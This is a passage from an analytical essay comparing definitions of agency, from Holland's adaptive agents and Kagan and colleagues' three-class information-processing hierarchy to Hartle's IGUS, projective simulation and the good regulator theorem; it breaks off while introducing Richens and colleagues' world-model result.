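Neither account requires an agent to be alive or to intend anything. Pobojewski reported for the University of Michigan's *Record* that Holland counted organisms, firms, people, viruses and "bits in a computer program" as possible adaptive agents. Holland's term "performance" covers profit in economics, fitness in biology and payoff in games.

In a cell, proteins serve as signals by setting off reactions that produce or activate other proteins. The eventual reward is reproduction, which may depend on thousands of signalling proteins interacting over hours, days or years. In a market, the messages include prices and the reward is profit. Bookstaber, in *Economics for Humans*, summarises the economic models of Holland and Miller (1991) as a loop in which agents observe their environment and act on rules of thumb, their actions change the environment, and they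 adjust their rules to the change. Holland and his colleagues at Santa Fe built an artificial stock market of this kind, whose traders learned to forecast prices. According to *Adaptive Computation*, the market reproduced several features of real markets that had puzzled economists who assumed fully rational traders.

A human trader and a cell can both be described as following if-then rules, but the trader may be able to state her rule and give her reason for it. The cell contains no list of if-then statements, and "if this protein is present, make that one" is a biologist's summary of its chemistry. Dennett would presumably not object to this, but someone who requires the rules to exist as separate states inside the system will want to know more about the cell before calling it an agent in Holland's sense.

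The agents in Echo, a simulated ecology Holland designed to model how natural selection creates complex structures, are simpler still. Smith and Bedau (2000) explain in *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?* that each agent is defined by a string of letters, its "chromosome". Some parts of the string are tags that other agents can detect, and others are hidden conditions that determine whether the agent will fight, trade or mate with an agent bearing a given tag. In one of Holland's illustrations, ants trade with caterpillars and attack the flies that prey on the caterpillars. An agent loses resources to a tax and can reproduce once it has collected enough to copy its string. Mutation and competition for resources change the population, but an individual agent's rules change only when it exchanges pieces of its string during mating.

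### A definition or a modelling convention?

Holland may have been defining agency, or he may only have been naming the parts of his models. There is a good case for calling his account a definition, since his theory depends on agents that adapt. Holland (1993) describes them as learning while they interact. Reason's *Learning Curve* (1996), a review of Holland's book *Hidden Order* (1995), credits him with seeing most clearly that evolutionary learning is the important property complex adaptive systems share. *From Artificial Life to Semiotic Agent Models* takes the book to define agents as rule-based elements, with inputs and outputs, whose rules can adapt to an environment. Such a definition would exclude the payroll program, which never changes its rules because of what happens to the payslips, and an ordinary thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser count as an agent.

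In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, the AI researchers Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) propose a definition of this type. They attribute "functional agency" to a system that meets three conditions. It uses information from its environment to act towards an objective, it represents how actions relate to outcomes, and it adapts its behaviour when that relationship changes, so as to maintain or improve its performance. A thermostat meets only the first condition. Functional agency comes in degrees, and the objective can come from outside the system. It is not entirely clear whether a classifier system would qualify, because its strengths record how much reward each rule has received, which is less than representing what each action brings about.

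Holland's criteria are also more than labels, because a system can fail them. Smith and Bedau ran Echo thousands of times and concluded that it lacked the variety of hierarchically organised groups that Holland considered typical of complex adaptive systems. But they were testing whether Echo as a whole was a complex adaptive system, and they still called its parts agents.

The case for treating agency as a modelling convention starts from how researchers use the word "agent". In agent-based modelling, an agent is usually any unit that the model represents separately, with its own state and rules. Epstein values such models because they show how rules of individual behaviour produce large-scale patterns, and the rules needn't change for that. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents of two kinds move if too few of their neighbours are like them. They tend to end up in largely separate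 areas, even if each would accept being in a minority. The agents follow one fixed rule throughout, and Schelling could run the model by moving coins around a board. Miller and Page (2007) develop a model of forest fires that begins with fixed, identical rules and only later adds adaptation and internal models.

Some agents in economics do even less. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders in an experimental market with programs they called "zero-intelligence" traders. The programs made random offers, subject only to a ban on trading at a loss, and the market still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. The result is interesting because the programs ignored what happened in the market. Economists called them agents, though they would hardly qualify if agency required processing information about one's environment.

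Holland's wording fits this reading better than one might expect. The phrase "adaptive agent" would be redundant if every agent adapted. He also doubted that the study of complex systems needed precise definitions of "complexity" or "emergence", since biology had advanced without a sharp definition of "life". He described computer models like his as exploring possibilities rather than actualities. A modeller can also often choose which units to treat as agents. A firm may be one agent in a model of an industry and hundreds in a model of its offices, and an ant colony may likewise be one agent or many.

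This choice may not be completely free. *The emergence of agent-based modeling in economics* treats economic individuals as bounded collections of decision rules, and attributes crises partly to those boundaries breaking down during rapid innovation. If that is right, some boundaries exist in the economy itself, not only in the model. Holland also thought boundaries were essential, because without them selection has no individual histories to act on, but he knew of no general theory of how they form.

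If agents must adapt, we also have to specify what adapts. Robert Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to breed strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy was a string of 70 bits. Sixty-four bits gave a move for every possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six supplied an imaginary history for the start. In QuantEcon's reconstruction, the best string after 80 generations averaged 2.67 points a round against five opponents, compared with 2.43 for tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. A string uses information about its opponent in every round but never learns. Only the population, which doesn't itself play, learns over the generations. If agency requires adaptation, then the strings are not agents, while the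 population meets at least that requirement.

The modelling convention therefore explains the general use of "agent" better, and that use is poor evidence about what agency is, because a model can treat cells, traders or coins as agents whether or not they are agents outside it. But classifier systems are still a serious test of the claim that information processing is sufficient for agency. They sense and act, their actions affect what they sense next, and they change their own rules according to the results, so a critic cannot object that they merely transform signals, as the payroll program does.

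The critic can still object that an empty reservoir doesn't destroy the classifier system. In Holland's description, it produces a persistent message and a poor measure of performance. If the modeller relabelled "food" as "poison" and rewarded the agent for keeping the reservoir empty, the same machinery would learn to do that. Echo's agents depend more directly on their resources because they can't copy themselves without them, but the modeller still wrote the rules that require this. Stuart Kauffman, who also worked at Santa Fe, required more than adaptive rules. He held that an autonomous agent must be able to reproduce itself and do physical work.

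## Three orders of information processing, from thermostat to adaptive system

An ordinary thermostat always follows the same rule, while Holland's classifier system changes its rules according to what happens when it follows them. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025; preprint posted January 2026) argue that a system whose rules never change through its own activity cannot be an agent. They want a test that applies equally to neurons, circuits and programs. Brett Kagan works at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that grows living neurons on electronic chips.

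They don't think behaviour alone is enough to classify systems. The best player at a poker table may lose because of bad cards, and two systems can perform equally well by quite different means. They therefore classify each system by how it turns input into output and whether that process changes.

### The three classes

A Class I system has no memory. Its output is

$$R(t) = \alpha(t)\,I(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

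where I(t) is the input at time t, R(t) is the output, and ε(t) is random noise that averages zero. The gain, α(t), is the factor by which the system multiplies its input. It can change over time, but only for reasons that have nothing to do with the input. A payroll program that multiplies hours by an hourly rate is a simple example. The rate may go up in January, but not because of the hours anyone worked, and anyone who knows the rate can work back from the pay to the hours. Kagan and colleagues regard this as characteristic of Class I: without the noise, one could recover the input from the output. Their own examples include ordinary resistors, simple reflexes and Rube Goldberg machines, however elaborate.

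A Class II system has memory but follows a fixed rule:

$$R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here 𝒯 is a fixed transformation that can filter or reshape the input. The equation shows only the present input, so 𝒯 has to include whatever the system retains from earlier inputs. Axelrod's strategies for the prisoner's dilemma work this way, since each remembers three rounds and looks up its next move in a fixed table.

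Blindsight is a more surprising example. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and respond to things they are not aware of seeing. Kagan and colleagues suggest that in one type of blindsight the remaining visual pathways transform the signal by preset criteria, and note that these patients report no sense of agency over their responses. But the lack of this sense is weak evidence that the processing follows a fixed rule.

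In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes. With time divided into steps, the simplest version is

$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

where 𝒯ₜ is the transformation at step t. The adaptation rule, 𝒢, determines the next transformation from the present one and the output it has just produced. Holland's classifier system seems to belong here, because the strengths of its rules affect what it does with a message, and using a rule changes its strength. The equations have no separate term for a reward from the environment, though, and the changes need not improve anything. Kagan and colleagues distinguish adaptivity in this sense from learning, which involves a goal or a reward.

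They claim that Class III processing is necessary for agency on a range of plausible definitions, and they say explicitly that it is not sufficient. But at one point they write, less carefully, that adaptivity can count as "a minimal expression of agency", which would make every Class III system an agent of some sort.

### Three simulated devices

Kagan and colleagues illustrate the classes with three simulations. The first is a "thermostatic switch" that multiplies its input by one of two constants:

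$$\alpha(t) = \alpha_{\text{off}}\,[1 - s(t)] + \alpha_{\text{on}}\,s(t)$$

The variable s(t) is 1 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. A timer flips the switch at regular intervals, so temperature does not affect it. The output follows the input instantly.

The second device is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received in the past. An internal state η represents this history, and the resistance M varies with it between a high value, R_off, and a low one, R_on:

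$$M(\eta) = R_{\text{off}}(1-\eta) + R_{\text{on}}\,\eta$$

The input is a voltage V and the output is a current, i = V/M(η). If R_off is 100 ohms and R_on is 20 ohms, 6 volts will drive 60 milliamps through the device when η is 0, and 100 milliamps when η is 0.5. The state changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = \frac{R_{\text{off}}}{\beta}\,\frac{V}{M(\eta)} - \lambda\eta$$

where β determines how strongly the voltage affects the state, and λ is the rate at which the state decays if there is no voltage.

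The third device is a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity, as sensory receptors do. Kagan and colleagues call it a "memristive bioreceptor", although it involves no biological material. It converts an external signal u into the voltage that the memristor receives:

$$V(t) = A(t)\,u(t) + b(t)$$

The amplification A and the offset b both change slowly in response to the device's own recent activity. The offset follows the rule

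$$\frac{db}{dt} = \gamma_b\,[\eta_* - \bar\eta(t)]$$

where η̄ is a running average of the memristor's state, η₍*₎ is a target for that average, and γ_b determines the speed of the adjustment. If the state has been below its target for some time, the offset rises and pushes it back up. A similar rule changes the amplification when the state has been varying more or less than a target amount.

### What the tests detect

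To test for memory, Kagan and colleagues fed each device a regular sine wave and plotted the output against the input. The switch produced two straight lines, one for each gain. The ideal memristor produced a loop, because its current at a given voltage also depended on earlier voltages. It retraced the same loop in each cycle. The adaptive memristor produced a loop that shifted and changed shape over the 50 seconds plotted. They take a loop as a sign of memory and a drifting loop as a sign of both memory and adaptation. They acknowledge that the shape of a loop doesn't measure how much of the past a device retains, or for how long.

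To look for adaptation more directly, they used a sine wave whose frequency rose smoothly from 0.1 to 10 hertz. They divided the recording into overlapping four-second windows and fitted a straight line to output against input in each. The slope is the local gain, and the intercept is the local bias. The switch's gain and bias were both constant. The ideal memristor's gain settled to a constant after an initial adjustment. The adaptive memristor's gain fell for about five seconds and then rose clearly at around 30 to 40 seconds, while its bias drifted upwards before declining.

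A simpler test used a square wave and measured how long the output took to change sign after the input did. The switch had no delay, the ideal memristor had a small, constant delay, and the adaptive memristor had a small delay that grew steadily.

The tests distinguish these three devices, but this is only modest evidence that they would work on other systems. Kagan and colleagues wrote the devices' equations themselves, so they knew the right answers in advance, and they did not try the tests on a brain, a neural culture or a program whose class was in doubt.

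The frequency sweep could also give the wrong answer. One of the paper's examples of Class II is a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones. For a filter with a cut-off frequency of 1 hertz, the fitted slope at frequency f is roughly 1/(1 + f²). The slope would fall from about 1 to about 0.01 over the sweep, although the filter's rule never changes. Repeating the sweep would help, because the filter would respond the same way each time, whereas a device that had adapted might not. The sweep could also give the wrong answer for a Class I device if something external, such as the weather, made its gain drift. The experimenter would then have to vary the input and see whether the drift changed with it.

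### Is a thermostat an agent?

Kagan and colleagues deny that a thermostat is an agent, and say most people would intuitively agree. They say it merely reacts, because it has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent at the low end of the scale, with "an absurdly simple control structure". They don't require agents to learn, and treat those that do as a subclass. They also cite Brustoloni's category of "regulation agents", which react to each input and neither plan nor learn.

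The appeal to intuition is unlikely to persuade Franklin and Graesser, who knew their conclusion sounded odd and accepted that as a risk of proposing a definition. Perhaps a more important difference is that the two groups look for different kinds of feedback. Franklin and Graesser require an agent's actions to affect what it senses later, as a thermostat's do when they warm the room. Kagan and colleagues require an agent's outputs to affect its own rules, and their equations would be satisfied even if the outputs affected nothing else.

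| System | Output affects later input | Has memory | Changes its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | No | No | No |
| Thermostat with one threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Axelrod's strategies | Yes, if the opponent responds | Yes | No |
| Simulated adaptive memristor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Holland's classifier system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone could require both kinds of feedback. Of these five systems, only the classifier system would then remain a candidate.

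Kagan and colleagues' classification of thermostats is also confusing. They list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers commonly use both names for a controller that switches fully on or fully off. By the second, they may mean a thermostat with two thresholds, which turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. At 20 degrees the heating could be on or off, depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last, so this thermostat has one bit of memory. But many household thermostats have a gap like this, to stop the heating from switching on and off every few seconds. If the gap puts a thermostat in Class II, many household thermostats belong there, even though the thermostat is the standard example of a memoryless system.

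Even a thermostat with one threshold doesn't fit the equation for Class I, where the gain must not depend on the input. A thermostat's input is the temperature, which determines whether it switches the heating on or off. The simulation satisfies the equation only because a timer operates the switch. One also can't recover the temperature from the output, since 12 degrees and 17 degrees both turn the heating on. Kagan and colleagues themselves list thresholding among the things a Class II transformation can do.

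The three-order classification uses two criteria, memory and whether the input can be recovered from the output, which sometimes conflict. The one-threshold thermostat has no memory but discards information about the temperature. The low-pass filter has memory, but someone with a complete, noiseless record of its output could reconstruct its input. The same is true of the ideal memristor if its initial state is known.

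The simplest fix is to use memory alone to separate Class I from Class II. A thermostat then belongs to Class I if it has one threshold and to Class II if it has two, and neither meets the condition for agency. A thermostat that revised its own heating schedule based on how well the last one worked might.

### Rewriting a changing rule as a fixed one

There is a more serious problem with the line between Class II and Class III. Since the memristor's current i equals V/M(η), the equation for its state can also be written as

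$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = \frac{R_{\text{off}}}{\beta}\,i - \lambda\eta$$

Over a short time step Δt, this gives

$$\mathcal{T}_k[V_k] = \frac{V_k}{M(\eta_k)}, \qquad \eta_{k+1} = \eta_k + \Delta t\left(\frac{R_{\text{off}}}{\beta}\,i_k - \lambda\eta_k\right)$$

where k numbers the steps. The state η determines the transformation 𝒯, and the next state depends only on the present state and the output. The next transformation therefore depends only on the present transformation and the output, which is the definition of Class III. Kagan and colleagues nevertheless put the ideal memristor in Class II, because the form of its equations and the constants in them stay fixed while only η changes.

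The same reasoning would put the adaptive memristor in Class II. The form of its equations and the constants in them are fixed too. If x stands for everything in the device that changes, namely η, A, b and the running averages, then

$$i = \frac{A\,u + b}{M(\eta)}, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = F(x, u)$$

where F is a rule that never changes. This works for any system that fits the Class III equations, because the adaptation rule 𝒢 is itself fixed. One can always treat the changing transformation as part of the system's state and describe the whole system as following a fixed rule.

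The literal definition of Class III is broad enough to include an incandescent light bulb. Current heats the filament, which raises its resistance, so the bulb's response to a voltage depends on the current that has already passed through it. The bulb satisfies the Class III equations just as the ideal memristor does. The condition is only supposed to be necessary for agency, so the bulb doesn't refute it, but a condition that light bulbs meet and some thermostats fail doesn't help much in detecting agency.

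Oxford's research repository still listed the paper as a preprint in June 2026, and there doesn't seem to be a published reply yet. The difficulty is much older than the paper. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed that an agent must be able to respond to stimuli, change its state without a stimulus, and change the rules by which its state changes. They held that whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features one chooses to observe. In another 2004 paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, they gave the example of a learning program. It appears adaptive to a user who sees only how it interacts with its environment, but someone who reads the code finds that it is "simply following rules".

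Floridi and Sanders could accept this result, since they already thought that whether a system is an agent depends on the level of abstraction. Kagan and colleagues would find it harder to accept. They reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system.

One reply is that a programmer who reads the code can still tell a program that revises a stored table of rules from one that only consults it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, distinguish between programs with modifiable and unmodifiable tables from the designer's point of view as well as the user's. They were concerned with moral responsibility, which they thought a designer retains even if the program can modify its whole table, but the distinction is useful here too.

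Kagan and colleagues could draw a similar distinction between layers of a device by asking what remains when some of its quantities are frozen. Freezing A and b in the adaptive memristor would leave a memristor with a working memory, whereas freezing η in the ideal memristor would leave only an ordinary resistor. The adaptive memristor therefore has an extra layer, which controls how the memory beneath it responds to signals. Putting all the changing quantities into one list x doesn't remove that layer. The freezing test also puts the light bulb in Class II, because a filament held at a constant temperature behaves as an ordinary resistor.

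This seems to be the best reply, and it gives sensible results for these devices. But it requires knowing how a system divides into parts, which may be hard to establish for a brain and which the input-output tests alone can't show. The adaptive variables do change more slowly than the memristor's state, but slowness isn't enough to define the upper layer, because an ideal memristor whose state took hours to settle would also produce a drifting loop in a two-minute experiment.

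The reply may also require reclassifying some systems. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks, which take their own earlier activity as input, under Class III. If training has finished and the connections are fixed, only the network's activity changes. Whether that counts as memory or as a change of rules depends on whether some of the activity controls how the rest responds to input. A similar question arises for language models with fixed weights.

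The line between Class I and Class II is much firmer. Two ideal resistors with the same resistance respond identically to the same voltage regardless of their history, and describing them differently cannot give them a memory that affects their output.

### Must an agent change its rules?

Even if the layers do separate Class II from Class III, it is unclear why an agent would have to belong to Class III. Imagine a woman whose brain stops adapting for one minute. Her neurons keep firing and she remembers what she was doing, but the neurons' connections and sensitivity cannot change. If she is thirsty and has a glass of water in front of her, she could presumably still pick it up to drink. That would be an intentional action on Davidson's account, since her desire and her belief about the water would cause it in the usual way.

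Kagan and colleagues might reply that a brain that could not adapt at all would stop working properly well within the minute. That may be true of human brains, but it would be a fact about how neurons work, and their framework is supposed to apply whatever a system is made of. They could also say that agency is a capacity a system has over a longer period. An animal that could never adjust to injury or to a change in its food supply would not remain an effective agent for long. This is a good reason to expect agents to adapt, but it doesn't show that they must be adapting, or able to adapt, whenever they act.

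They objected that the thermostat cannot evaluate alternatives, but changing one's rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing that. The adaptive memristor changes its rules without comparing any options. A chess program with fixed rules can compare thousands of possible moves by working out what the board would look like after each.

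## Modelling the environment as the mark of an agent

A chess program can compare possible moves because it has a model of the game. Some physicists and philosophers think an agent is a system of this general kind, one that processes information to model its surroundings and uses the model when it next interacts with them. How strict this view is depends almost entirely on what counts as a model.

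### A minimal definition

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) wanted a notion of agency that physicists could use without first settling what minds or intentions are. Their paper, *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, defines an agent as an information-processing system, whatever it is made of, that models its environment in a way that prepares it for later interactions.

A model in their sense can be very simple. A system gets data by interacting with its environment, and sorting the data into categories is enough to produce what they call a data model. Formally, a data model is a set of elements with relations between them, so one can compare the complexity of two models by counting their elements and relations.

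They rank agents by the models they build, adapting a scale from the physicist Hans Briegel. At the lowest level, for example, an animal looking for food sorts smells into "food" and "not food" and approaches the food smells. At the second, its internal models affect one another, so that classing a place as dangerous changes what it classes as food there. At the third, it keeps a history of its own earlier inputs and responses, gives these patterns different weights, and uses them to respond to something new. An agent at this level may also be able to compose situations it has never met and prepare for them.

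The definition excludes systems that have a rich internal structure but never interact with their surroundings, and systems that interact but have no structure for organising what they pick up. Storing information is not enough, so a photographic plate would not qualify. Ants qualify, and in some contexts so does the anthill. A spam filter presumably qualifies too, since it sorts messages and treats them accordingly. Barzegar and colleagues, however, deny that it is a "Bayesian agent", because it calculates probabilities without having degrees of belief.

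They also accept that agency depends on how one describes a system. An atom could be an agent if a physicist treats it as a composite of particles, but not if she treats it as a single unit. Floridi and Sanders would be comfortable with this, but Kagan and colleagues would not.

### Hartle's robot

The physicist James Hartle described an earlier and more concrete design in *The Physics of 'Now'* (2005). He called it an information gathering and utilizing system, or IGUS, a term he had coined with Gell-Mann. Hartle wanted to explain why people experience a past, a present and a future although the laws of physics single out no present moment. He argued that these are features of how certain systems handle information, and illustrated this with a simple robot.

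The robot has a row of memory registers, P₀ to Pₙ, each holding one image of its surroundings. At regular intervals it erases the oldest image, in Pₙ, moves the others along one place, and puts a new image in P₀. A process called U uses all the registers to update a schema, much as in Gell-Mann's account of adaptation. A second process, C, combines the schema with the newest image to predict what will happen and decide what to do. The older images affect the robot's behaviour only through the schema.

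Hartle mentions a frog that has to predict where a fly will be. Suppose a robot frog has four registers that record, in centimetres, how far a fly has moved along a branch. Its schema is the fly's average movement per step over the last four images.

| Step | P₀ | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | Schema (from U) | Predicted next position (from C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 cm per step | 8 |
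| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 cm per step | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | about 1.7 cm per step | about 10.7 |

At step 1 the frog expects the fly at 8 centimetres, and at step 2 it is there. The frog then expects it at 10, but the fly slows and reaches only 9. U therefore lowers its estimate of the fly's speed, and C makes a more cautious prediction.

Hartle also imagined a "No Schema" robot, which makes decisions directly from all its registers. Such a frog could calculate

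$$P_0 + \frac{P_0 - P_3}{3}$$

and would strike at exactly the same places. Whether a frog has a model of the fly's speed then depends on whether its circuits contain a separate quantity for the speed, and its behaviour can't settle this. The schema begins to matter when it contains something the registers have lost. Suppose flies always turn back at a twig 12 centimetres along the branch, and the frog last saw this a hundred steps ago. A frog with a schema may still expect the turn, while a frog with only its last four images cannot. Hartle allows for this, since his robot's schema can include regularities from long before the oldest image. He also thought evolution would favour schemas because they save computation.

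He later used the term IGUS very broadly. In *What are the Realities* (2021), he still requires an IGUS to create and update a schema, but his examples include cockroaches, bacteria, an aeroplane on autopilot and a thermostat. It is hard to see how an ordinary thermostat qualifies, since it doesn't update a schema.

### Trying out actions in memory

Hartle's robot makes a prediction and acts on it, but *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011) describes a robot that can rehearse an action and then reject it. Its memory is a network of "clips", short fragments of remembered perceptions and actions. A new perception activates a clip, which activates another with a certain probability. This random walk continues until a clip triggers a movement.

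They illustrate this with a game in which a robot guards a row of doors. An attacker shows a symbol, such as an arrow, and then goes to the next door on the left or on the right. The robot doesn't know what the symbols mean, and it earns a reward if it moves to the correct door. For each symbol s and action a, its memory contains a weight h(s,a), which starts at 1. The probability that the symbol's clip activates a given action's clip is

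$$p(a\mid s) = \frac{h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} h(s,a')}$$

A reward adds 1 to the weight of the action that led to it. The first time the robot sees a left arrow, it has an even chance of choosing the correct action. If it guesses correctly, that action has a weight of 2 and the other has a weight of 1, so the probability of the correct action rises to 2/3.

The robot also tags each pairing of symbol and action according to whether it earned a reward last time. When the random walk arrives at an action without a good tag, the robot can hold back and try again, up to a limit R on the number of attempts. Once the correct action has a good tag, the chance of choosing it is

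$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

With p at 2/3, this is 67% for a robot that acts on its first thought, 89% for one allowed two attempts, and 96% for one allowed three. In simulations averaged over 1,000 runs, robots allowed two attempts learned faster than robots allowed one. Briegel and De las Cuevas also let the weights decay, so that the robot forgets. When the attacker reversed the meaning of the symbols after 250 rounds, robots that forgot adapted sooner than robots that didn't, but never became as accurate.

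In this simple version, the robot's memory contains hardly any model of the attacker. It records which responses to each symbol were rewarded, as the strengths in Holland's classifier system do, but not where the attacker went. The full design comes closer to modelling, because clips can be sequences of perceptions and actions, and the robot can combine old clips into episodes that never happened.

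Briegel (2011), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, considers this detachment from immediate action a step towards freedom. A sea slug learns when experience reshapes its reflexes, but only an animal with a more complex memory can recall something without moving. That animal's past would still determine what it does, so Briegel adds randomness. He agrees that a random movement is no freer than a determined one, and puts the randomness in the memory, where it produces new possibilities for the animal to consider. Choosing among randomly generated ideas would make the animal harder to predict from its surroundings, but it isn't obvious that it would make the animal any freer.

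Barzegar and colleagues regard Briegel's notion of agency as very close to their own but less minimal, because it requires memory. They say something similar of Hartle's notion, which relies on a single model, whereas theirs allows a hierarchy of models. On their account, both notions therefore describe particular kinds of agent that rank above the most minimal ones.

### Between Rovelli and Tononi

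Barzegar and colleagues take a position between a weaker account of agency and a stronger one. They attribute the weaker one to the physicist Carlo Rovelli. In his relational interpretation of quantum mechanics, a system's quantum state is the information another system has about it, and any physical system can be the observer. They take this to mean that any physical system can be an agent, and object that physicists wouldn't need the word "agent" if it meant only "thing that interacts".

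Rovelli's *Agency in Physics* (2020) distinguishes several notions of agency, and describes agency as "the breaking of an approximation under which dynamics appears closed". For example, a physicist might describe the balls on a billiard table as if nothing outside the table affected them. If someone reaches in and moves a ball, that description fails, and the physicist may call the person an agent because her description left out whatever moved the hand. On this account, agency depends partly on the description. A falling ceiling tile would also break the approximation, so this criterion alone doesn't distinguish the person from the tile. Rovelli's *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) goes further, describing an agent that collects information, analyses alternative futures and chooses between them. That agent has more in common with Briegel's robot than with an arbitrary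 physical system.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues give the stronger account, in which an agent must be at least minimally conscious. They use a measure called integrated information to determine how far a system constrains itself as a whole. Barzegar and colleagues agree that an agent's parts must interact, and that the more complex agents are more than the sum of their parts, but they want to define agency without relying on a theory of consciousness. This is sensible, if only because biologists can already study what ants do with information, while nobody knows how to establish whether an ant is conscious.

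### The electron

A position between these two has to exclude ordinary physical systems, and Barzegar and colleagues have trouble doing so. They first say that an elementary particle can't be an agent because it has no parts, but that four electrons could have enough structure to model their environment. In a note, they then concede that one electron might qualify, because its position and spin are separate "degrees of freedom", or ways in which its state can vary, and it could perhaps use them to categorise its surroundings. Later in the paper they say outright that such an electron would count as an agent, as would a pair of electrons.

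They admit that this is counterintuitive and consider two remedies. One is to keep the definition and rank agents by the complexity of their models, which would make an electron an agent of the lowest grade. The other is to raise the threshold for agency. They add that having degrees of freedom does not by itself make a system an agent, because an agent must use its model in later interactions, and they maintain that their definition is not so minimal that it is trivial.

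Whether a system is an agent then depends on what it means to *use* a model. Barzegar and colleagues list three minimal ingredients: more than one degree of freedom, an internal structure for the acquired information, and some correlation between that information and what the system does later. A door hinge seems to have all three. It has parts, rain makes it rust, and the rust affects how it responds to the next push. One could say that the hinge has sorted its past weather into wet and dry and now acts on the result, though Barzegar and colleagues presumably wouldn't.

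Their account of representation doesn't settle whether the hinge is an agent. They argue that a model represents its surroundings, and doesn't merely resemble them, because an agent acts on the model. We would therefore need to know whether the hinge is an agent before we could apply the account to it. They deny that the account is circular, on the grounds that agency determines what a model represents and not what a model is. Even if they are right, we still need another way to decide whether the hinge is an agent.

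Barzegar and colleagues consider a stricter definition, from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), which requires a system to define its own individuality, to be the source of its activity and to regulate that activity by norms. They suggest three levels (systems, autonomous systems and agents), in which only an autonomous system could be an agent. This would exclude the electron, because an autonomous system is a network of parts that depend on one another. But they think the requirement about norms is too strict, and they don't say clearly whether they accept the rest of the definition.

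Another remedy, borrowed from Dretske, would require the model to affect behaviour because of what it indicates. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, describe a good example in the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. If warmth stops being a sign that oxygen will run low, the bacteria can evolve to weaken this connection, so the connection depends on what warmth indicates. Rust, however, stiffens a hinge regardless of what the rain indicated, and no comparable process adjusts the electron. The remedy would still count Dretske's thermostat as an agent, at least if the connection can be one that an engineer made, but this is a problem only for those who are sure that thermostats aren't agents.

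### Acting without an inner copy

Supporters of embodied cognition, who think that cognition depends on the whole body and its skills, deny that animals get around by consulting an internal copy of the world. In their view, an animal comes to a situation ready to act in certain ways and doesn't need beliefs about what is there. A slogan associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston is that an agent doesn't *have* a model of its world but *is* one.

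The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple vehicles that appear to pursue goals. One has two light sensors at the front, each connected to the wheel on the opposite side. A light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, which steers the vehicle left, towards the light. The vehicle can follow a moving light, but no part of it represents the light's location. Horibe and Suzuki argue that its apparent goal is an observer's interpretation and does not come from a model inside the vehicle.

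Barzegar and colleagues reply that their definition is neutral on this question. The modelling may take place in the brain or the body, as long as something in the system varies with what is outside and can, under the right conditions, help the system prepare for what comes next. The vehicle's wheel speeds vary with the light and steer it, so the vehicle probably counts as a modeller of the lowest grade. Their reply answers the objection by making "model" mean little more than a correlation that guides movement. Someone who thinks animals act without models could accept all these facts about the vehicle and still not call the correlation a model.

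### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seemed to prove that successful control requires a model. Researchers often summarise their "good regulator" theorem as the claim that whatever can control a system must be a model of it. If control did require a model, Braitenberg's vehicle would have to contain one after all.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is about regulators, which act on a system to keep some outcome steady. Steadiness is measured by entropy, so the best regulator is the one that gives the outcome the lowest entropy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, explain that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, the best regulator has a deterministic policy, meaning it always responds to a given state with the same action. Conant and Ashby called this matching of actions to states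 a model.

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be calm or windy, and a regulator has to keep the draught in a room constant by opening or shutting a window. If it always leaves the window open, the room is draughty half the time, and the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. If it always keeps the window shut, the room is never draughty, and the entropy is zero. This second regulator is perfect and its policy is deterministic, so it satisfies the theorem. But it does the same thing whatever the weather, just as a window nailed shut would, so the mutual information between its actions and the weather is zero.

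The theorem also leaves out whether the steady outcome is good. A heating system that keeps a house at exactly 5 degrees all winter achieves zero entropy, even though the house is too cold for its occupants.

### What a general agent must encode

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations. Richens and colleagues set out to show that this can't be true of a sufficiently general agent.

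They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′|s,a), which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two available actions, and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, and it always sees which state it is in. It follows a deterministic policy, which takes the goal and the history so far and returns an action.

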